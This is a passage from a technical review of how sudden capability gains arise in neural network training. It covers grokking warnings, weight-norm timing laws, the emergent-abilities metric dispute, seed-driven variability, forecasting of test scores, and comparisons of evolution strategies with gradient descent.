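These warnings come long before generalization, but they are little help in predicting when it will happen. In the first row, the warning came at the same step in every run, while generalization came anywhere from steps 2,900 to 7,500. In the second, the run with the earliest warning was the last to generalize. Xu fits a power law in which the lead time grows slightly faster than the generalization time. This law can't forecast generalization during a run, because the generalization time is its input.

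The length of the warning also depends on what counts as generalization. In the first Dyck run in the table, the lead is 2,700 steps if the network has to hold 98% accuracy over three checks, but only 400 if it has to reach 95% once. False alarms are also a concern. Xu reports no false alarms in six control runs without weight decay, but this means only that those runs didn't generalize. It doesn't show whether the alarm went off. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, the curvature that the alarm tracks grew 30- to 50-fold in control runs that didn't generalize.

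Xu also intervened in training to test whether the measure reflects a cause of generalization. Suppressing the part of the gradient outside the main directions of learning delayed or prevented generalization on SCAN, Dyck and modular arithmetic. Boosting the measure had mixed effects. A single large push roughly halved the time to generalize on Dyck but stopped SCAN from generalizing within its training budget, and boosting made no difference on modular arithmetic. Repeated small amounts of noise reduced SCAN's time to 8,500 steps. Xu calls this a 32% speedup, but it is only about 11% below the fastest undisturbed run, which took 9,500 steps. The measure is therefore probably related to the mechanism, at least on some tasks, but it is more useful for predicting that a run might generalize than for predicting when.

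### Can the size of the weights set the date?

The weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, is even easier to monitor. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) found that on modular addition the norm rises during memorization, then falls. Networks generalize when it reaches a particular value. For a given task size and weight decay, that value varied by only 1–2% as the amount of training data changed. In one set of runs, changing the learning rate tenfold changed the generalization time sevenfold but changed this value by less than 1%. The jump was much easier to predict from the weight norm than from the number of training steps.

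To test whether the norm matters causally, Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple *ρ* of the critical value. The networks still generalized, but the time they took followed

$$T \propto e^{\alpha\rho}, \qquad \alpha \approx 7.5$$

Holding the norm 10% higher therefore roughly doubles the delay. The same exponent fitted four task sizes. The law flattens when the norm is more than about 25% above the critical value. The exponent roughly doubles on an attention network without normalization layers, and adding LayerNorm, which rescales a network's internal signals, changes the relationship. The delay on sparse parity only partly follows the law.

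A developer who has already trained many similar networks could use the norm to estimate when the next one will generalize. But the critical value comes from runs that have already generalized, so the law can't predict when a capability will first appear on a new task. The law may not even apply to a new task, since Truong and colleagues cite other researchers' examples of networks that generalized while their norm was rising.

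Other internal measures change too late to warn of a jump. Effective rank estimates how many independent directions a network uses to represent its inputs, and a falling rank suggests that the network has found a simpler solution. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) found that in a simple network, the rank settled at least 10,000 steps after generalization. Measuring it at the jump would overstate its final value by a factor of three to five, or 1.3 to 1.5 in a transformer. The timing depends on the architecture, so a measure can work as a warning in one network and fail in a similar one. In one transformer, 87% of the fall in rank had happened by the jump, but adding LayerNorm alone reduced that to 25%.

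### How far does this extend to language models?

Small arithmetic networks train repeatedly on the same few thousand examples. Language models usually train on an enormous collection of text about once, so there is no obvious moment when a model has memorized the training set but not yet generalized. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for a similar gap between memorization and generalization in ten saved checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a passage as memorized once the model's error on it became low and stayed low. They then compared groups of passages with related benchmark questions in mathematics, coding, common sense and specialist knowledge.

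Li and colleagues found that the model began to generalize at different times on different groups of data, with longer delays for harder material. The training error on a group had already leveled off when performance on the related questions rose, so it didn't predict the improvement.

The sharpness of those rises is less certain than the delays. Li and colleagues grouped the benchmark questions by when the model started answering them consistently correctly, and any group chosen this way will tend to improve at about the time used to select it. Ten checkpoints also give a very coarse picture of the rises. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, also point out that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so the improvement might come partly from the fine-tuning.

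Li and colleagues offer two measures that developers can use during training. OLMoE sends each piece of text through a selection of its components, called experts. After the training error on a passage had leveled off, the routes for different passages continued to grow more alike, and the choice of experts became more consistent from layer to layer. Both measures need only training data and correlated strongly with benchmark scores, so they are useful for tracking generalization. But a correlation across ten checkpoints of one model is weak evidence that they could predict a jump.

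Muckatira and colleagues ran a more controlled test on grammar, using much smaller models with 35 to 130 million parameters. For each question, the model had to prefer a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The researchers separated questions whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text from the rest, and saved the model every 100 steps for 2,000 steps. For five of the six types of grammar that met their criteria, the model reached 80% accuracy significantly earlier on the phrases it had seen, while for the sixth there was no delay on the unseen phrases.

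Random splits of the questions rarely produced delays as large, so the sizes of the two groups don't explain the result. However, phrases common enough to appear in the training text may simply be easier. The criteria also excluded grammar that the models learned very early or never learned well, so we can't infer how common such delays are from the five out of six. Both studies provide evidence that generalization is delayed in language models, but the evidence that it is sudden is much weaker than in arithmetic.

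If a language model does learn different skills at different times, its average error can fall smoothly even when it learns some of those skills abruptly. A smooth training curve would then reflect overall progress well but be of little use for predicting when a particular skill will appear.

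## Do abilities appear suddenly as models are scaled up?

Grokking happens within a single training run, but the better-known dispute about sudden abilities is over comparisons between models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) started the dispute by calling an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Scores for Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern, but the rise came at 68 billion.

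Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. One of their examples is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example, and its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which shared the basic design, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters. The next smaller PaLM had 62 billion, so the results don't show whether the rise was sudden or gradual over that ninefold increase in size.

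### When the scoring creates the jump

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a test gives credit only when all 20 tokens of an answer are right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it earns credit with probability *p*²⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.08% |
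| 0.80 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

Raising the accuracy per token from 0.90 to 0.99 lifts the success rate from 12% to 82%. A researcher who counted wrong tokens would see steady improvement down the whole table, while one who counted correct answers would see almost nothing and then a leap. This is the main objection that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo raised in 2023 in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*

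Small tests make the effect worse. A model with an accuracy of 0.70 per token solves about one question in 1,250, so on a test of 100 questions it will most likely score zero and seem to lack the ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, every GPT-3 model they tested scored above chance. When they counted wrong tokens instead of correct answers, performance improved smoothly instead of jumping.

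Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that had supplied many of the reported cases. More than 92% of those cases used either exact match, as in the table, or multiple-choice grade, which is 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. That figure is harder to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics overall. They got better evidence by comparing metrics directly. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped, the jump disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities.

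Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss (the error in the model's probabilities) improved among small models whose scores stayed near chance. They still thought that scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, because abilities also seemed to emerge on classification tasks, where a model doesn't have to get a long answer entirely right. Multiple-choice grading also has a threshold, since a tiny change in probability can change which answer a model picks. But the average score over thousands of questions will jump only if many of those answers change at about the same model scale.

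Sometimes the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. For example, a program with one wrong token may not run. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes this point and adds that researchers may find the smooth metric only after the ability has appeared. Even a good smooth metric can predict the all-or-nothing score poorly. If a developer predicts an accuracy per token of 0.97, give or take 0.02, the success rate on 20-token answers could be anywhere from 36% to 82%.

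Some improvements also remain sudden when the metric is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested saved checkpoints of language models on two collections of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval, and plotted the results against pretraining loss. Performance rose sharply once the loss fell below a threshold, whether the researchers measured accuracy, the Brier score or the probability of the right answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into models' internal workings, likewise concludes that the choice of metric explains only some of the reported cases.

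### One model size, two kinds of outcome

Most graphs in this dispute show one trained model at each size, which hides the effect of random chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, measured that effect by training small transformers at each size, using 200 random seeds for addition and 250 for counting. The addition networks were trained on problems of length up to 35 and tested on problems of length 40. The counting networks were trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested on sequences of 60.

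At many sizes, some networks did well on the longer problems and others mostly failed, with few in between. Suppose successful networks score 0.90 and failed ones score 0.05, and increasing the size raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%. On a scaling graph, the average score would rise only from 0.39 to 0.56, but the most common score would jump from 0.05 to 0.90.

If a developer trains one model at each of the two sizes and the outcomes are independent, there is a 36% chance that the small model fails and the large one succeeds, which looks like an emergent ability. There is a 48% chance that both get the same result, and a 16% chance that the larger model appears to lose the ability. Two developers using identical recipes could therefore see the ability appear at different scales, so gradient training has some of the timing uncertainty that people associate with search.

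Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in their addition networks. The most common score jumped at a particular size. The average score, the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average among those runs all changed more gradually, apart from a sharp change between two and three layers. They could make the same task look smooth or sudden by choosing which seed to plot. Using the same seed at different sizes doesn't link the networks in such a plot, because it gives them unrelated starting weights.

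On counting, the average score fell and then rose again as networks of a fixed depth got wider. It fell because the share of runs scoring above 50% temporarily dropped, even though the runs that did score above 50% kept improving. From the average alone, a developer might conclude that larger networks had become worse at counting, rather than less likely to learn it.

The clusters don't come from exact-match scoring alone. Zhao and colleagues also averaged the loss on each answer's worst token over the test, and the results still clustered even though this measure has no threshold. A skeptic could object that it puts all the weight on the worst token, as exact match tends to do, but the team's experiments on larger models use a measure that doesn't.

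For those experiments they used Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. Pretraining such a model 80 times would cost too much, so they randomized its last attention layer and output layer 80 times and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. The results for the version with half a billion parameters depended on the mixture:

| Share of MMLU questions in the training mixture | Accuracy across the 80 runs |
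|---|---|
| 5% | Mostly near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| More than 20% | All around or above 25% |

Since each question has four options, guessing scores 25%. Models that scored near zero were failing to give a valid answer, so much of this jump comes from learning the test's format. In the 10% mixture, the ordinary loss on MMLU also had more than one peak, and the probability of such a departure from a single peak arising by chance was less than one in a thousand. In the 5% mixture, the loss showed clusters that were not visible in the accuracy scores. The training loss had a single smooth peak across the 80 runs, so models that are almost equally good at predicting their training text can differ sharply in a particular skill.

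With the 10% mixture, the 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around 25% or more. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its size, but they trained it for five passes through the data and the smaller model for only two, so the extra training may have contributed. Randomizing the top of a finished model also disturbs it much less than starting again. The experiment shows that chance can produce divergent outcomes in a real language model, but not how often this happens in full pretraining.

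More scale doesn't always make the outcome more certain. In another experiment, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a cruder one, which moves the first auxiliary verb. Three-layer networks scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules give different results, and few reached 100%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had consistently learned the wrong rule.

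These results also show a real threshold. The smallest addition networks never handled the longer problems, whatever the seed. Highly successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers when Zhao and colleagues varied the depth, or at two attention heads per layer when they varied the width. They take these sizes to be the minimum capacity the task requires. The most common score jumped only at larger sizes, so a researcher with one run per size would probably put the threshold too high. Success suddenly becomes possible at the minimum capacity, and its probability changes gradually after that.

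### How sudden gains add up to a smooth curve

Pretraining loss falls smoothly with scale even though some abilities don't. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer an explanation. Suppose a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the *k*-th skill helps with a share *p*ₖ of the text, and these shares follow a power law, then

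$$p_k \propto \frac{1}{k^{\alpha+1}} \quad \Rightarrow \quad L_n - L_\infty \propto \frac{1}{n^{\alpha}}$$

where *L*ₙ is the loss after *n* skills and *L*∞ is the loss that would remain after learning all of them. Each new skill removes a fraction of about *α*/*n* of the loss still left to remove. With *α* = 0.4, the tenth skill removes about 4% and the hundredth about 0.4%. The steps soon become too small to see on a graph of the total.

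Michaud and colleagues tested this with 500 versions of the sparse parity problem, mixed so that their frequencies followed a power law. The network learned each version abruptly, but at different times, and its average loss fell smoothly.

The result depends on the spread of frequencies. If all 500 versions had been equally common and equally hard, the network would have learned them at about the same time and the total loss would have dropped in one large step. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, prove a related result for an idealized two-layer network trained by gradients. Their skills differ in strength, meaning how much each contributes to the target output, instead of frequency. If the *k*-th skill has strength *k*^(−*β*), with *β* greater than ½, the network learns it abruptly at a time proportional to *k*^*β*.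 The total error then follows

$$\text{error}(t) \propto t^{-(2\beta-1)/\beta}$$

until the network runs out of neurons. With *β* = 1, the hundredth skill takes about a hundred times as long as the first, and the error falls as 1/*t*. If the strengths differ only by a constant factor, the learning times are too close together to produce a power law.

Both models treat skills as separate. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) notes that this leaves out how skills depend on one another. If several abilities need the same missing skill, learning that skill could make them all appear at once, a larger jump than these models predict.

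The evidence from real language models is mixed. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. Some tokens became easy to predict at one model size, but most improved at several sizes. The researchers suggest that predicting the latter draws on several skills, though they acknowledge that a gradual process might explain the data more simply. Some of the abrupt drops in loss could also be noise, because there was only one run per size.

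*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a much larger scale, with over 110 training runs of models with up to 6 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens and fitted an S-shaped curve to each. Typically the loss stayed high, dropped over a limited interval and then leveled off. Many tokens dropped early in training and progressively fewer did so later, roughly following a power law. Using only the distribution of these drop times and one average shape for the drop, they could reconstruct how fast the total loss fell against training steps, data or model size.

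That strongly supports a smooth total made of uneven parts, but it is weaker evidence of instant learning, because an S-shaped curve can also fit a fairly slow decline. Predicting a single token is also much narrower than having an ability. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) comes closer to studying abilities by grouping examples whose losses change together. It found groups in arithmetic and English text that improved in interpretable breakthroughs while the overall loss stayed smooth.

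Wang and colleagues also compared the same tokens across three runs with different seeds and found that the drops came at similar times. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the clusters in Zhao and colleagues' work, because the two groups measured different things. Wang and colleagues tested ordinary text from the same sources as the training data, while Zhao and colleagues mostly tested skills that their training data only weakly determined, such as handling longer problems than any in training. Luck probably matters more for those skills, which include much of what people want from a new model.

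### Forecasting what a larger model will do

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often developers could use a simple formula to predict a model's test scores from its loss. Of 46 tasks from an earlier study, 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. The other 28 (61%) include sudden breakthroughs, but also scores that got worse, changed direction, fluctuated or showed no trend, so the 61% isn't an estimate of how often abilities jump.

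Performance on the same task can also scale differently from one experiment to another. Scores on a test of common-sense questions changed direction with scale in one project but followed a clean trend in a second, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On two other tests, changing the text used to measure the loss changed which training data seemed better. Lourie and colleagues used models from two earlier projects. They say better methods may yet make these forecasts reliable.

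The best score that anyone will reach may be easier to forecast than one model's score. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses thousands of models to estimate the score that strong developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. It fits these limits to earlier models and checks them on later ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models within the limit was less than two percentage points from the expected share. In mathematical reasoning, however, the attainable score for a given amount of compute kept rising, so limits based on older models soon became too low.

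Another approach is to find a better early signal than loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model predicts each token of a solution written by an expert, since a model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the next step of a correct solution. On reasoning tests left out of the fitting, rankings of 18 models based on these measurements had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss.

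Patel and colleagues also used early checkpoints of one 7-billion-parameter model to forecast its final accuracy after about 18 times as much training. The table shows the error in percentage points for four of the ten benchmarks and the average over all ten.

| Benchmark | From expert solutions | From loss | From compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
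| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of ten | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The new method halves the average error but has much larger errors on some tests, and no single version works best on every test. All ten benchmarks are fairly simple question-answering tests. On harder reasoning tests, Patel and colleagues extrapolated their signal but not the accuracy, and they didn't try tasks in which a model acts as an agent.

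In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, instead of using a formula, to forecast the rest of a training run from its first 20%. Its average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula, even though the formula was given the future loss. The network also picked the better of two runs 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the formula. Its 80% prediction ranges contained 77.6% of the results, so its uncertainty estimates were about right.

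A forecaster can have a low average error and still miss a sudden jump, because it can do well on the long flat stretches of a curve. Hu and colleagues report equally good results on 13 tasks left out of the forecaster's training, but the 66 tasks appear to be nine benchmarks plus the 57 subjects of MMLU, so most of the 13 were probably MMLU subjects much like those it had trained on. The forecaster has also learned only from classification tests and published training runs, which provide little evidence about abilities that no open model has yet acquired.

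## Does changing only the optimizer change the shape of progress?

The previous sections mostly show plateaus and jumps on different problems, with search tested on Royal Road functions and gradient training on arithmetic and text. An experimenter can separate the effect of the optimizer from that of the problem by keeping the task, the network and the starting weights fixed and changing only how the program updates the weights.

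### Why small mutations follow the slope

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyzes a simple search over a network's weights. The search adds a small random number, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, to every weight. It keeps the new weights if the error doesn't rise and otherwise restores the old ones.

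In the one-weight model from the first section, raising *w* from 1 lowers the error. If σ is tiny, the error is almost a straight line over the range of the mutations, so the program keeps nearly every upward mutation and rejects nearly every downward one. Counting rejected trials, *w* rises by an average of σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, per trial.

With many weights, only the part of a mutation that lies along the slope decides whether the program keeps it. The parts in other directions are as likely to be positive as negative, so they average to zero. The average step therefore points straight down the slope:

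$$\text{average step} = -\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{\nabla U}{|\nabla U|}$$

Here *U* is the error, ∇*U* is its gradient and |∇*U*| is the gradient's length. This is gradient descent with steps of a fixed length. If the program instead accepts a harmful change with probability e^(−βΔ*U*), where Δ*U* is the rise in error and β sets how strict the rule is, the average step becomes −(βσ²/2)∇*U*, which is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. In both cases each run also moves randomly in every direction, so it is a noisy version of gradient descent.

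Whitelam and colleagues tested this by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. For a network with 90 weights, the average error over 1,000 evolutionary runs from the same starting point closely followed the gradient-descent curve. The average over 100 runs also matched for a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights. The match got worse as the mutations got larger. With large enough mutations, the search no longer followed the gradient-descent curve but could still learn, and with even larger ones it stopped learning.

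The equivalence applies to the shape of the curve, not to the number of steps needed. To reach the point at which Whitelam and colleagues compare all 90 weights, gradient descent took a million steps and each evolutionary run took ten million mutations. Their formulas also show how the number of trials needed grows with network size. Under the strict rule, each trial moves the network 0.4σ down the slope on average, but adds random movement of about σ√(*N*/2) for *N* weights. Downhill movement grows in proportion to the number of trials, while random movement grows with its square root, so downhill movement becomes the larger of the two after about π*N* trials if the slope keeps the same direction. This takes about 280 trials for 90 weights and three billion for a billion weights.

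### What an average over runs can hide

If small mutations reproduce gradient descent, they should also reproduce its plateaus and sudden drops, so the lack of a gradient doesn't by itself make progress jumpy. But the agreement is closest for the average over many runs, and a developer usually has only one.

Under the growth law from sparse parity, in which a weight grows at a rate equal to its own square, random mutations can make the timing of a jump much less certain without changing its size. A weight that starts at 0.01 reaches 1 at time 99. If mutations early in the plateau nudge it to 0.012, it reaches 1 at about time 82, and if they nudge it to 0.008, at about time 124. Each run has the same sharp rise, but the average over runs climbs gradually across more than 40 units of time.

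The averaging step in the proof also becomes less accurate in such cases. Averaging the noisy runs gives the average of their slopes, which can differ from the slope at their average position once the runs spread out over a curved surface. Smaller mutations reduce the noise accumulated over a whole training run under the strict rule. They don't help under the rule that sometimes accepts harmful changes, because the search needs proportionally more of them. When Whitelam and colleagues simulated this second rule, the average of the runs followed gradient descent, but individual runs bore little resemblance to it.

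The result also needs a differentiable error. An all-or-nothing score usually has no slope, so the mutations amount to a random walk, like the drift on a Royal Road plateau. The result applies to changes in weights, which can be made arbitrarily small, unlike the replacement of one program instruction with another. Whitelam and colleagues exclude evolution of a network's structure and searches that combine members of a population, though they point out that adding their simple acceptance rule to a more complicated method would make that method approximate gradient descent too.

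*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) proves a related result for a search that tries many random steps from one point and takes the best. On a smooth surface, the chosen step approaches the gradient step as the steps shrink and the number of candidates grows without bound. Practical searches are far from that limit. By the paper's formula, a random direction in a network with just 100 weights has about one chance in 10³¹ of falling within 30 degrees of the gradient.

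They nevertheless trained a network with 9,854 weights to recognize handwritten digits using 20 candidates per step, and its accuracy passed 60% after 800 steps. Their explanation is that many directions lead downhill, so the search doesn't have to find the steepest. They don't show a gradient-trained run for this experiment, so we can't compare the shapes of the two curves. But Kucharavy and colleagues did measure how often random changes help, and found that about half did at random starting weights and none did at the optimum. A search that keeps only improvements will therefore go longer between gains as it approaches an optimum, while gradient descent keeps moving at every step, but by smaller amounts. This makes the late part of a search curve look more like a staircase, even when the surface being searched is smooth.

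### Evolution strategies

Large language models have far too many weights for the one-mutation-at-a-time method. Evolution strategies use the information in each mutation more efficiently. The program makes *N* copies of the model, adds different random noise ε to each, scores them all, and moves the original weights θ toward the noise that scored well:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

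Here α is the learning rate and *Z*ᵢ is how far copy *i* scored above or below the average, in standard deviations. The method optimizes the average score of the noisy copies, not the score of the original model alone. Suppose a model passes a test only if one weight exceeds a threshold. About 2% of the copies pass when the weight is two standard deviations of noise below the threshold, and 16% pass when it is one standard deviation below. The method can use this difference to move the weight toward the threshold, even while the original model fails every time. The original model's score jumps when the weight crosses the threshold, but a log of the copies' scores would show a rise beforehand. Much farther below the threshold, no copy passes, so the scores don't indicate which way to move the weight.

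Optimizing the average over copies also changes which solutions the method tends to find. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2018 experiment by Joel Lehman and colleagues on a network with nearly 167,000 weights. Evolution strategies produced networks that were more robust to random changes in their weights than networks trained with a conventional estimate of the gradient, because a solution scores well on average only if nearby solutions also score well. The method is therefore close to gradient training on a slightly different surface.

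Qiu and colleagues then applied it to models with billions of weights, using only 30 copies. They compared it with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods that score a model's answers and use gradients to make the better ones more likely. The main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. All the methods had the same number of training evaluations. The table shows accuracy for four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model.

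| Parameters | Before fine-tuning | Best gradient-based result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |

The largest rise between models of neighboring sizes is about 23 points with either kind of optimizer, but the ability appears at different sizes. A developer who used only the gradient-based methods would conclude that the smallest model couldn't learn the task, and would then see the ability "emerge" at 1.5 billion parameters.

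Qiu and colleagues also measured variation between runs when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers. Over four runs, the standard deviation of the final reward was 0.004 or 0.008 with evolution strategies, depending on the settings, and 0.038 to 0.062 with GRPO. This is limited evidence against the idea that search must be less predictable than gradient training, because four runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and runs with similar final scores may still have reached a given score at different times. On Countdown, Qiu and colleagues report that evolution strategies usually needed less than a fifth as many evaluations to reach the same level as the gradient-based methods.

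Later work makes the advantage look less general. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) objects that the original study used a single dataset for most of its work and didn't properly examine how models degrade during continued training. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a newer 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks. After 100 iterations, evolution strategies scored 75.1% on Countdown and GRPO scored 74.5%. Evolution strategies were ahead by 3.6 points on mathematics and behind by 6.8 on chemistry.

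The routes to these similar scores were very different. After Countdown training, evolution strategies had moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO. Hoy and colleagues explain this as a random walk through directions that barely affect the task. For a model with *d* weights, *T* iterations and *N* copies, their theory predicts a total distance of about

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{dT}{N}}$$

With α = 0.00075, four billion weights, 100 iterations and 30 copies, this gives 87, and the measured distance was 87.3. Almost all the movement was therefore noise. When Hoy and colleagues moved the original model gradually toward each finished one, accuracy rose quickly over a short distance in GRPO's direction and slowly over a long distance in the evolution strategies direction. Plotting accuracy against distance in weight space would make evolution strategies look smoother, but mainly because most of that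 distance is unrelated to the task.

The noise did affect other abilities. After training on all four tasks in sequence, the evolved model's score on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's had risen to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, the evolved model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3. Hoy and colleagues also measured how much each method changed the model's outputs on other tasks, relative to the change on the task being trained. Over three seeds, this ratio averaged 0.53 (standard deviation 0.41) for evolution strategies and 0.23 (standard deviation 0.11) for GRPO. A method can therefore be consistent on the score it optimizes but erratic on other tasks, which matters if that score doesn't measure the capability of interest.

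### Does suddenness need gradient descent?

Grokking offers another way to test whether gradients cause sudden improvement. Miller and colleagues found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes, which shows that it doesn't need a neural network. But they trained those models with the standard gradient methods SGD and Adam, so their experiments don't show whether it needs gradients. They predict that it could occur wherever error and complexity guide the search for a solution, with or without a gradient, but they didn't test this on an evolutionary search.

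Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, removed gradient descent altogether. They used a kernel machine, which predicts the answer to a new example from its similarity to the training examples. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Solve directly for the predictor that fits the training data exactly.
2. Measure which features of the input most affect its predictions.
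3. Rescale the inputs to emphasize those features, and start again.

On arithmetic modulo 61, accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near zero for about eight iterations and then rose quickly to 100%. Training error was zero throughout, so it could not be used to predict the rise. Meanwhile, the learned features steadily approached the pattern that solves the problem. One measure of this progress compares the features with those of the finished model, so, like restricted loss, it can be computed only in hindsight.

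This shows that a sudden rise doesn't require gradient descent. The method never follows a gradient of the error, although it does use derivatives to measure the importance of each input. The result doesn't show that search behaves the same way, because the method doesn't propose variants or select among them. Eight iterations is also less quick than it sounds, because each one retrains the whole predictor.

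*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) offers a tighter comparison. It varies the learning rule for a network trained on addition modulo 31 while keeping the data and starting weights the same. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same kind of algorithm, based on adding angles. With some of the other rules, the network memorized the training pairs and never generalized. With the usual gradient method, the algorithm was spread over the equivalent of 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. A modification that gave every neuron an equally strong learning signal raised this to 254, with test accuracy about two points lower.

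That difference hardly shows in the addition scores, but it affects what the network learns next. The more concentrated networks learned subtraction about twice as fast, mostly by recruiting neurons they had barely used. Changing the optimizer can therefore change when a network gains a later ability, even if its current score looks the same. Sager and colleagues tested only rules that compute a direction for improvement, so their results don't extend to mutation and selection.

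Guess-and-check is the furthest a method can get from gradient training. It draws complete sets of random weights until one fits the training data. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang et al., 2023) found that with very few training examples, networks found this way were about as accurate on unseen data as networks trained by gradients. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves that randomly chosen networks that fit the data will generalize, given enough examples, if a much smaller network could also explain the data.

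The finding is disputed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) cites later experiments by Peleg and Hein that identified confounding factors and found guess-and-check inferior to gradient descent, especially in wide networks. Alexander and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, widening the network makes guess-and-check no better than ignoring the data, while adding depth can make it generalize perfectly.

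Whichever side is right, this dispute is about the search's final performance, not its timing. Guess-and-check can end with good performance without making gradual progress along the way. Each guess is independent of the last, so the waiting time is as unpredictable as that of a blind search for a complete Royal Road block.

### Outer loops that follow gradients

An outer loop can use gradients too. Suppose the outer loop adjusts the learning rate η of the one-weight model. Starting from *w* = 1, one inner step leaves an error of (32η − 4)². At η = 0.05, the error is 5.76 and its slope with respect to η is about −154. The negative slope indicates that a higher rate would reduce the error, so the outer loop doesn't have to try one to find out. If it keeps following the slope, it reaches η = 0.125, where a single inner step reduces the error to zero.

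Oh and colleagues used gradients in this way to discover their reinforcement learning rule. Their outer loop adjusted a network that sets the targets for learning agents, based on how changes to it would affect the agents' later performance. The rule can change by small amounts because it consists of adjustable weights. Google researchers instead found Lion, one of the optimizers in Sager and colleagues' comparison, by evolving short programs. Lion uses only the sign of a running average of past gradients. A program either takes the sign or doesn't, so a gradient-based outer loop could reach Lion only if someone had first designed a continuous range of rules that included it.

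But gradients in the outer loop don't guarantee gradual progress. After 100 inner steps in the one-weight example, a learning rate of 0.24 leaves an error of less than a millionth, while 0.26 leaves an error of about 77 million. The error is differentiable everywhere, but repeated inner steps turn a small change in the learning rate into a huge change in the error. To compare how steadily gradients and evolution improve learning rules, researchers would need to measure the rules throughout each search, not just at the end.

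### What would a fair comparison need?

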